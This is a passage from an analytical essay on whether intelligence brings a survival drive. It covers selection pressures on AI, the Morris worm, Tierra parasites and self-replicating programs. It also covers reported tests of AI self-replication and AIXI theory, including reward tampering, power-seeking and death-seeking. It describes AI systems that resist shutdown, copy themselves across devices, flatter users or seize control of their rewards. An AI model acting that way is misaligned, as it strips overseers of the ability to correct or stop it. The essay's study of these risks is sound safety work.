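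An enactivist could reply that winning matters only to the people who built AlphaZero, so the goal is really theirs. This is a reasonable way to use the word "goal", but it doesn't make the program any less able. Nor does a system need goals of its own to be dangerous. A guided missile has none in Jonas's sense, but it can still kill people near its target. And a system that could plan would have the same instrumental reason to stay in operation whether its goal was its own or someone else's.

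Agüera y Arcas distinguishes between how intelligence arose and what it requires. At an event described in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he defined intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. In *Evolutionary Transition*, the last chapter of his book, he says that today's AI is intelligent by any reasonable definition, although it has no "obligate drives", meaning needs it must satisfy to keep existing. The best version of the view seems to be that the need to survive may explain why intelligence first appeared on Earth, but that not every intelligent system must have that need.

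He also doubts that intelligence leads to endless accumulation. An animal that never stopped eating or never stopped resting would die. People don't seem to maximise a single quantity either. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people chose between gambles in a series, and at each step they tended to take the one with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning. Yet they preferred the first gamble in the series to the last. If each gamble had a fixed value to them, that value would have to rise at every step and still end up lower than it began.

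This is good evidence about individual organisms. But a bindweed plant with enough light still spreads, and its descendants will fill the field unless something stops them. The habits of evolved creatures also don't settle what would happen if someone built a machine to maximise one quantity. Man and Damasio's proposal deserves some caution because giving a robot needs would mean deliberately adding a survival drive, which animals got from natural selection.

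### What developers select for

In *The Resource Frame* (2025, substantially revised January 2026), Eric Drexler argues that a survival drive is not the default for AI. He thinks people expect one because every intelligent creature they have met evolved biologically. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and every ancestor of a living organism survived long enough to reproduce and had to stay alive to do anything else.

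Developers select designs, training methods and data that lead to useful AI systems. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on its tasks. Neither process rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. Even a bad intermediate version is useful, because training uses its errors to adjust the parameters, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing. Developers can also use published research to copy good ideas between unrelated systems, while bats could never copy the wings of birds. Many copies of a system can share what each has learned, so the knowledge remains even if none of the individual copies do.

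Drexler therefore compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Dairy cows produce far more milk than their wild ancestors, but depend on people to look after them. He expects AI systems to show what he calls responsive agency, which means applying their intelligence to a task when asked, without pursuing projects of their own.

Domestic animals are an imperfect example for Drexler's purposes, because breeders started with animals that natural selection had already shaped. Centuries of breeding have made cows docile, but a cow still tries to get away from a wolf. Language models have no wild ancestors, but they learn from the writing of people who wanted to live and often wanted money and power. Drexler accepts that models can pick up such patterns and act on them, so imitation is another possible source of self-protection, besides selection and reasoning. He expects imitated behaviour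 to depend on context and to be easier to change than a drive that organises everything a creature does. That sounds right, but a system that imitates self-protection well could still cause a lot of trouble before anyone changed it.

Drexler accepts the argument for instrumental convergence for systems that act on final goals, but he thinks people often forget this condition and apply the argument to anything sufficiently intelligent. He also accepts that trial-and-error training or deliberate design could produce a system that protects itself. He calls these contingent risks, which developers can avoid, rather than the result of a drive built into intelligence.

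He adds that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would become dangerously autonomous, while he has to show only that some designs would not. This is an effective reply to anyone who claims that the danger is inevitable. But it leaves open which designs companies will build and keep using, and a safe design protects people only if it is used.

### What competition might select for

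Hendrycks expects competition to favour the dangerous designs. AI systems will meet his three conditions for selection: they will differ, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread more widely than others. They don't need to reproduce or have unbroken lines of ancestors, because new systems resemble old ones whenever developers modify an earlier model, reuse its training data or imitate a rival's product. Generations can also pass much faster than in biology.

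Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and one so involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to influence later systems. Restrictions on behaviour could disappear in a similar way. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so a company that uses the second may beat its competitors. Hendrycks calls traits like these selfish, meaning that they help an AI spread at people's expense, whether or not it has any intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI's behaviour as selfish even when it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, because humans lose some control.

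Hendrycks also expects some AIs to protect themselves for instrumental reasons, for example by persuading their owners that an easy-to-reach off switch makes them less reliable. Selection and reasoning could reinforce each other. Selection would preserve the systems that happened to be hard to remove, and any that could reason about their own removal would find new ways to make it harder.

One of his own examples, web browsers evolving under competition, shows that being hard to remove is a limited advantage. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. But it became slow, unreliable and incompatible with much of the web, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft had made the browser hard to remove, and the browser itself did nothing to stay in use. So selection for products that are hard to abandon can operate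 for years without giving any of them a survival drive, though this might not hold for an AI that can influence its owners.

The full Price equation helps show what Drexler and Hendrycks disagree about, because it has a second term for changes between one generation and the next. Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off, and competition alone would raise the share to three quarters in the next generation. If developers found and removed the trait in a third of those systems, the share would return to a half. Hendrycks predicts that competition will outpace such corrections, because careful developers lose business to careless ones. He accepts that strong coordination between countries and companies could prevent this. Drexler's comparison with breeding assumes people will continue to decide which traits to keep.

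Hendrycks and Drexler reach different conclusions, but both worry about AIs that learn to please people. Hendrycks puts usefulness first in his list of traits that help an AI spread, and warns that AIs may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Drexler's main worry is that AI systems will become extremely good at pleasing people, in ways that weaken people's judgement and control over their own lives. Because both anticipate flattery, seeing it in an AI is poor evidence for either side.

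Their predictions about survival differ more clearly. If Drexler is right, self-protection should appear mainly in systems whose training or design encourages it, or in situations that prompt them to imitate people, and developers should be able to reduce it without making the systems less useful. If Hendrycks is right, self-protection should become more common over successive generations wherever competition is intense, even when nobody intends it. The most informative test would compare systems that do their jobs equally well but differ in how hard they are to switch off. Hendrycks's argument implies that those that are harder to switch off will stay in use longer and have more imitators.

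## Self-copying programs: spreading and consuming without a plan

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) on the internet. By the next morning it was running on thousands of computers, and many of them had slowed to a halt or crashed, though Morris hadn't meant to stop any of them.

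*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeal ruling that upheld Morris's conviction, explains what went wrong. Morris wanted to show that network security was poor, and he designed the worm to use little processor time so that it wouldn't attract attention. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and was supposed to copy itself there only if it didn't. But Morris realised that programmers could protect their computers by making them always report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

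Morris underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Suppose nearly every computer within reach already has a copy, and each copy makes 14 checks an hour. Two of the 14 checks will produce a new copy, so the number of copies triples every hour, and a computer that starts with one will have about 81 after four hours. He had also arranged for the worm to stop when someone shut the computer down, but that typically happened only every week or two. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to remove the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help.

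A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the often-quoted figure of 6,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which estimated that 10 per cent of the institute's computers had been infected. Someone then applied that percentage to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, although the share of vulnerable computers varied between sites. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites were rid of it within two days. It mainly wasted computing and staff time, which the Harvard researcher valued at between $100,000 and $10 million.

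The worm fits Flint's definition of an optimising system fairly well. If the target is a network in which every vulnerable computer runs a copy, the worm moved towards it from almost any starting point, and a computer that someone cleared but didn't repair would soon be reinfected. But Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to compare possible plans, which the worm did not do. It also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it kept applying the one-in-seven rule even when the extra copies were crashing the computers it ran on. Morris would have chosen a different rule if he had known this would happen, so the worm resembles the thermostat, which adapts only if we count its designer as part of the system.

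Dennett's intentional stance leads to the wrong prediction here. Someone who assumed the worm wanted to spread unnoticed would have expected it to stop copying itself when computers began to fail, but knowing the one-in-seven rule would have led them to predict the crashes.

The worm was not intelligent by any of the usual definitions. It ran on only two kinds of computer, so it did not succeed in a wide range of environments. It acquired no new skills, and it had no model of the network, the network's operators or its own effects on them. It also couldn't reconsider what it was doing.

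### Parasites in Tierra

Worms and computer viruses copy themselves but don't evolve. Tom Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, calls this fortunate in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), but he wanted to study programs that did evolve. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, so he invented a language of 32 instructions in which random changes were less likely to break a program, and a simulated computer called Tierra to run it. The programs were only data on the real computer, so they couldn't spread to other machines.

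Ray compared processor time to energy and memory to space. Each program in Tierra gets a short turn on the processor, and all the programs share a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there.

When about 375 of these programs have filled most of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program usually moves up the queue when it makes an error, and down when it successfully carries out one of two difficult instructions. The reaper therefore tends to remove faulty programs early, and a program's chance of removal generally rises with age.

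Tierra also introduces mutations by flipping bits at random. Ray generally set it to flip one bit for every 10,000 instructions executed, plus one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, about one in 12 to one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contains a copying error.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One kind, only 45 instructions long, can arise from a single flipped bit, which turns the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with that error measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, so the offspring can use the copying routine of a complete program nearby.

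The parasite has less to copy than its host, so it multiplies faster when hosts are plentiful. As hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from one to use its copying routine. Their failed attempts count as errors, so the reaper removes these parasites and the hosts recover.

Ray found several other kinds of program, many of which exploited or resisted earlier ones:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it gets copied |
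|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses the routine of a nearby host |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Parasite that gets round resistance | 51 | Persists alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and takes over the processor time of parasites that use its routine |
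| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when similar programs are next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Lies between social programs and captures the processor as control passes from one to the other |

The hyper-parasite makes parasites copy it, a trick that looks cunning but that the program didn't work out. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It then replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so the parasite uses its processor time to make hyper-parasites. The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and the trick evolved because programs with the right changes left more copies.

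Parasites overcame host resistance largely by trial and error. Ray tested 15 different parasites of length 51 against one of the resistant hosts, and only one could persist alongside it.

The population of programs in Tierra adapts to the effects of its actions, although no single program does. When Ray's settings favoured short programs, small parasites multiplied. When he gave longer programs extra processor time, programs usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. The population therefore passes something like Kenton and colleagues' test, though only over many generations. Like natural selection, it learns slowly and cannot look ahead.

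Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their dominant programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He thinks the programs had probably become too long to copy accurately, a problem that a planner could have foreseen. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a 1,000-instruction program gains an average of one error each time it reproduces.

### Replicators from random code

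Ray wrote the first replicator in Tierra himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether replicators would appear without anyone writing one. They started with 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In their main language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

In each round, or epoch, the researchers joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then separated the two halves. The instructions could overwrite any part of the joined program, so a program could change both itself and its partner. The researchers never scored the programs or selected the better ones.

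A program that copies itself over its partner turns one copy into two. To detect when such programs had taken over, the researchers used a measure they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = bits per byte expected from the byte frequencies alone − bits per byte after compression

In a random mixture, the two numbers are almost equal, because there are no repeated sequences to compress. When copies of one program fill the mixture, it compresses to almost nothing and the difference becomes large. The difference became this large within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

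Replicators that happened to be present at the start explain very few of the takeovers in the longer runs. The researchers ran another 1,000 random mixtures for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three of them. When they added one working replicator at the start, it took over 22 per cent of the time. If replicators present by chance do about as well, only about 14 of the 1,000 mixtures probably started with one.

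Random mutation wasn't necessary either. Replicators took over about as often without it. When the researchers also fixed the pattern of pairings, replicators took over in roughly half the runs. The researchers concluded that most replicators arise because programs modify themselves and each other.

A follow-up with two of the same authors has revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises a replicator directly, without waiting for it to take over. On average, interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs had been tested. Generating programs completely at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions. Interaction is therefore one way to find a replicator, but not an especially good one. A takeover still requires interaction, because a replicator that never meets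 another program has nothing to copy itself onto.

Yudkowsky's measure helps explain why replicators appear so readily. One random program in 29 million is a replicator, so finding one counts as about 25 bits of optimisation. Finding one on a single attempt would be impressive, but it is unremarkable for a computer that tries tens of millions of programs.

In a language called SUBLEQ, which has only one kind of instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. In a modified version of the language, they got this down to 25 bytes. No replicator arose on its own in either version after billions of executions, although one that they added by hand often took over. The chance of getting 25 particular bytes right at random is 1 in 2^200. Some of the bytes could probably vary, but even if only 100 bits had to be right, a random search would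 have almost no chance of finding them.

Before the first replicator appears, the mixture is barely an optimiser, since a suitable random process finds a replicator sooner. Afterwards, the mixture fits Flint's definition much better, because copies spread through mixtures with very different contents and can replace copies that are destroyed. A new replicator is still easily lost, because half the time it is the second program in its pair, so its partner's code runs first and may overwrite it.

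These replicators spread, persist and take over memory that other programs occupied, though they have no goal and nobody designed them to do this. As with bindweed, the explanation is selection rather than instrumental convergence.

This success doesn't show that the programs are intelligent. In another language the researchers tried, a single byte can copy itself onto the start of its partner. Like Legg and Hutter's bacteria, that byte would score very well if intelligence were measured by number of offspring, but all it can do is copy itself. The 64-byte replicators are more elaborate, but they don't predict anything or learn from the programs they overwrite.

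### What the ability to model an opponent adds

The technology writer Azeem Azhar thinks the Morris worm is a warning about current AI agents. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) responds to a July 2026 incident in which many copies of an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Azhar argues that this kind of risk doesn't depend on whether AI models have agency, volition, consciousness or moral standing. He also points out that software can turn one isolated example into a million without much else changing.

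The worm supports his point about harm. It stopped computers at universities and military sites without being intelligent by any of the usual definitions. It could have done much worse without being any cleverer. Computer experts told Hoy and colleagues that a slightly different version could have erased files. Two days would have been enough for that version to do permanent damage.

The comparison is weaker for stopping the program. Every copy of the worm followed the same rules, so defences that worked against one worked against the others. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published repairs about a day after the worm's release, and the worm could not respond.

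It was Morris, not the worm, who foresaw human opposition, and he tried to protect the worm by making it hard to detect and read and by adding the one-in-seven rule. He correctly predicted that a false yes could stop the worm, but he couldn't change the rule after release, and the extra copies made the worm impossible to miss. A program that could itself model the people running the network might have made fewer copies, or noticed that they were installing repairs and tried another approach.

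Azhar describes current AI agents as combining knowledge about networks and security, and as acting with something like discretion and deception. A system doesn't have to be conscious to do these things, but it does need to predict how people will react and choose its actions accordingly, which is a large part of what many people mean by intelligence. It is also close to agency as Kenton and colleagues define it. So Azhar seems right that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness, but his claim about agency is too strong unless by agency he means more than adapting to the effects of one's actions.

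There is some evidence that AI would make a replicator more adaptable. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at the AI company Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. A replicator spread across such devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. In simplified tests, a larger model, GLM-5.2, completed every step of replication, and Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match it by the end of 2026.

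But the tests left out much of what a defender would do. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* that the researchers got past security for the models in one experiment and made it trivial to get past in another. Marco Figueroa, a security researcher, accused Anthropic of fearmongering. Anthropic acknowledges that a fully independent replicator is still theoretical. A model's ability to copy itself through a weakly defended network is real, but it is poor evidence that the model could outwit people trying to remove it.

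Intelligence can also slow a replicator's spread, because an intelligent program needs more hardware. Many copies of the Morris worm could run on one 1988 computer. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers linked fifteen Android TVs to run a single model with 26 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator's numbers to take days to double. If doubling took three days, growing from one copy to 6,000 would take more than five weeks, whereas the worm spread to thousands of computers overnight. Five weeks is plenty of time to respond if somebody notices the replicator. People noticed the Morris worm within hours because it overloaded the computers it ran on, but a replicator that could predict what administrators look for might avoid overloading them.

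## The ideal learning agent AIXI, which need not care whether it is destroyed

The Morris worm was hard to get rid of, though it wasn't intelligent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is close to the opposite case. By one well-known definition nothing could be more intelligent, yet it might destroy the computer it runs on to find out what would happen.

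### Turning a definition into a number

Legg and Hutter score an agent by how well it achieves goals across many environments. They imagine the agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over all environments μ

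Here π is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, could be a maze or a game of chess, and it includes the rule for handing out rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. Σ means we add up the weighted rewards for every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's score.

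Suppose there were only two environments. One is a game of finding out which button pays, with a 2-bit program and so a weight of 1/4. The other is chess, with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) A chess specialist expects 0.2 in the button game and 1.0 in chess, while a simple learner expects 0.8 and 0.2. Their scores are:

specialist: 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/32 × 1.0 = 0.081

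learner: 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.2 = 0.206

The specialist has the higher unweighted average, but the learner's weighted score is two and a half times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of their definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the weights can affect which agent ranks first. If both environments in the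 example had the same weight, the chess specialist would come first.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. It starts with a list of every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments that predicted something else. It then works through every possible sequence of future actions and observations, takes the action with the highest expected total reward, and repeats the process after the next observation.

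No computer could do this, because no program can calculate K exactly and there would be far too many futures to consider. Legg and Veness therefore tried to develop a practical approximation to the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). AIXI also uses unlimited computation, so it would do very badly by Yudkowsky's definition, which divides optimisation by the resources used. It does not evaluate whether its reward is worth having, so it lacks the kind of reflection that Müller and Cannon require.

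AIXI gets the highest possible score, but it doesn't do well in every environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a proof by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI doesn't reach the best possible performance, however long it has to learn. It can overestimate the risk of exploring, and without exploring it doesn't get the evidence that would correct the estimate.

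### The anvil problem

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player. AIXI likewise assumes that its way of choosing actions will stay the same whatever happens in the environment.

This would be a mistake if AIXI controlled a robot and ran on a computer inside the robot's head. AIXI could predict that its camera would go dark if an anvil landed on the computer, but not that the calculation choosing its actions would stop. In a remark quoted in *Anvil Problem*, Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

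More evidence wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem when two such agents meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither considers the true environment.

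Hutter suggests a remedy in which a person watches AIXI and presses a button to reward or punish it. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, one speaker objects that punishment would come too late if AIXI had already destroyed itself. The other replies that the person could start lowering the reward as soon as AIXI begins to lift the anvil. This would probably work for anvils, and AIXI generalises so well that it might learn to avoid other damage too. But it would do this to avoid punishment, and would still not expect damage to its computer to affect its thinking.

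One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) objected by imagining AIXI running on several machines in different cities that share their data. Whenever someone destroyed a machine, AIXI would lose its camera and robot arm in that city. It could learn from this to protect the buildings that house the machines, without ever understanding that they contain parts of itself. This seems right as long as one machine survives to do the learning. AIXI can therefore have a reason to protect hardware when it can observe that losing the hardware reduces its reward, but it has no built-in reason to treat its own computer differently from a useful tool.

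AIXI could be dangerous even if it didn't care whether its computer was destroyed. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever they chose to reward. For example, if people could reduce its reward, AIXI would expect to get more by controlling the reward itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines Self-AIXI, a variant that is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. One term in its formula acts like a bonus for gaining more control, so this variant would seek power partly as an end in itself. An agent of this general kind could therefore be skilled at gathering resources and still fail to protect the machine it runs on.

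### What happens when the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, moved the agent's code into the environment, where events can alter it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code, so the agent can lose its program but not its hardware.

They also gave the agent a "delusion box", which can replace any observation with a false one before it reaches the agent. The box stands for any shortcut a real system might find for tampering with its own sensors or rewards.

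Ring and Orseau compared four agents based on AIXI, each with a different aim. The first seeks reward, the second seeks observations showing that it has achieved a particular goal, the third tries to predict its next observation, and the fourth tries to learn as much as possible about its environment.

They first assumed that nothing could alter the agents' code. The reward-seeker uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r per step without the box, it starts using the box no later than when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 0.5. The goal-seeker fakes the observations that show success, and the predictor gives itself observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

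Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In the case they analysed most closely, the environment could replace the reward-seeker with only one other program, which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. A reward-seeker that knows this can collect a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact and nothing afterwards, so it maximises reward by keeping its program intact. Ring and Orseau conclude that it behaves exactly like a "survival agent", whose only aim is to preserve its original code.

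Nobody gave the reward-seeker a survival goal, so survival is clearly an instrumental goal here. But the result depends heavily on the box. Once the agent can guarantee itself the maximum reward, it only has to stay intact. Without the box, it would have to earn its reward and might accept some danger to do so. The argument therefore applies more strongly to agents that control their own reward than to reward-seekers in general. Ring and Orseau think it applies well beyond their special case, but they argue for this rather than prove it in general.

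The other agents are harder to predict. The goal-seeker might pursue its goal without the box, or it might first make itself safe, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box. False observations are easy for the predictor to predict, but they prevent it from seeing danger coming. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it can't investigate anything without it, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

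Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI, because it does what its designers intended. It may still be unsafe for other people, since an agent that seeks to learn everything about its surroundings could run experiments that harm them.

Caring only about survival can also make an agent ignorant. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

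### When death counts as zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that AIXI's mathematics already contains something like death. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability that nothing arrives. AIXI can't act again without a new observation, so Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

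"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent like AIXI behaves as if death were a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to choose this value, because the agent's total reward stops changing once no more rewards arrive.

This makes the scale of the rewards surprisingly important. Suppose an agent has ten steps left. It can do its job well for 0.5 per step, do it badly for 0.3 per step, or do something that kills it immediately. Then suppose that its designers subtract 1 from every reward:

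| Plan | Total with the original rewards | Total after subtracting 1 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 5 | −5 |
| Do the job badly | 3 | −7 |
| Die immediately | 0 | 0 |

The change is harmless for an immortal agent, which has only the first two plans, because doing the job well still beats doing it badly by 2. For an agent that can die, the change turns death from the worst plan into the best, so the agent avoids death at +0.5 per step and seeks it at −0.5.

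Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as another action can lead to some reward. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The agent knows as much and plans as well in both cases, so a difference in intelligence can't explain why it behaves differently.

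Designers can prevent the reversal by representing death explicitly and changing its reward along with the others. If the reward for death is −1 per step after the subtraction, dying immediately gives a total of −10 over the ten steps and is again the worst plan. But most designers would have no reason to suspect that this is necessary, because adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in the usual theory.

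A positive scale doesn't make the agent protect itself at any cost. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance*, a safe action pays 1 and a dangerous action pays 2, but the dangerous one has an even chance of ending everything before it pays. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. The values of always choosing the same action are:

safe: 1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

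dangerous: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent chooses the safe action. If the dangerous action gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, its value would be 4/3 and the agent would choose it, even though doing so would probably kill the agent within a step or two.

AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it is bad at learning its own risk of death. Suppose it starts with two theories it considers equally likely, one that it is perfectly safe and the other that it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. Under the dangerous theory, its chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If it survives them, the probability it gives that theory falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, even if the theory is true. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero as it goes on surviving, whatever the real risk.

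The estimate covers only the actions AIXI actually takes. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it has no evidence that it would survive a jump, and may still predict that jumping would kill it. But when it takes risks and survives, it becomes more confident that those actions were safe. Unlike an animal, it has not inherited useful fears from its ancestors, because it has none.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. An agent that sought death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. They admit that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. For example, an agent that could not reach its own off switch might try to provoke people into switching it off.

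Interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death can also be disputed. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for doing so. They propose treating it as ignorance of what comes next, and examine an agent that assumes the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is 0 for ever, which has the same value as death. But if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 for ever, and the agent no longer has a reason to seek the end of its observations. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Still, under their alternative, whether the agent seeks death depends on how its designers interpret the missing probability, as well as on the scale of the rewards.

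### Can something so easily destroyed be intelligent?

One might object that AIXI can't show that intelligence and self-preservation are separate, because it isn't intelligent in any useful sense. An adult who dropped an anvil on their own head to see what would happen wouldn't seem intelligent either.

One of Bensinger's readers replied that their own children would have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake without parents watching them. We expect small children to learn, and don't conclude that they lack intelligence. Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually developed one.

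It isn't clear that AIXI would learn that it can die. One reader pointed out that watching an identical twin being destroyed wouldn't teach it this, because its own observations would continue. *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that redefining how AIXI responds to actions it didn't choose might solve the problem in practice. Engineers could harmlessly interfere with its computer so that its robot arm sometimes moved in ways it hadn't chosen. AIXI could then learn that physical interference disrupts its actions, and would have good reason to expect an anvil to disrupt them permanently.

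An example from Legg and Hutter supports a different reply. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who gives it. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if the choice turns out badly.

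This argument defends an agent that dies through bad luck well, but it only partly defends AIXI. The person at the table had no evidence of a gun, whereas AIXI could have excellent evidence about anvils and computers and still miss the obvious conclusion that an anvil could destroy it.

The objection is therefore a fair criticism of AIXI, but the flaw may be repairable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter favour a version called reflective AIXI, which can consider environments containing agents like itself but still needs unlimited computation. They are less convinced by a more radical proposal from Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is only part of the data in the environment's computation. This proposal seems to cover every problem that comes from an agent being part of its world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

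The objection also shows that Legg and Hutter's measure leaves out the possibility of the agent being destroyed. Every environment in their formula keeps sending observations forever, so an environment can stop rewarding the agent but can't destroy it. An agent can therefore get a perfect score without understanding that it is mortal.

Someone could define a new measure that includes environments able to destroy the agent. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring agents would usually protect themselves. But this would be partly a result of the scoring, since a dead agent collects no more reward. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and death still counted as zero, the agents that died soonest would score highest.

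So an agent can be very good at achieving goals without wanting to survive. To predict whether this kind of agent would resist being switched off, it would help more to know how its rewards compare with the value it assigns to being off, and whether its model of the world includes the computer it runs on.

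## A machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis: the argument that any goal leads to seizing resources

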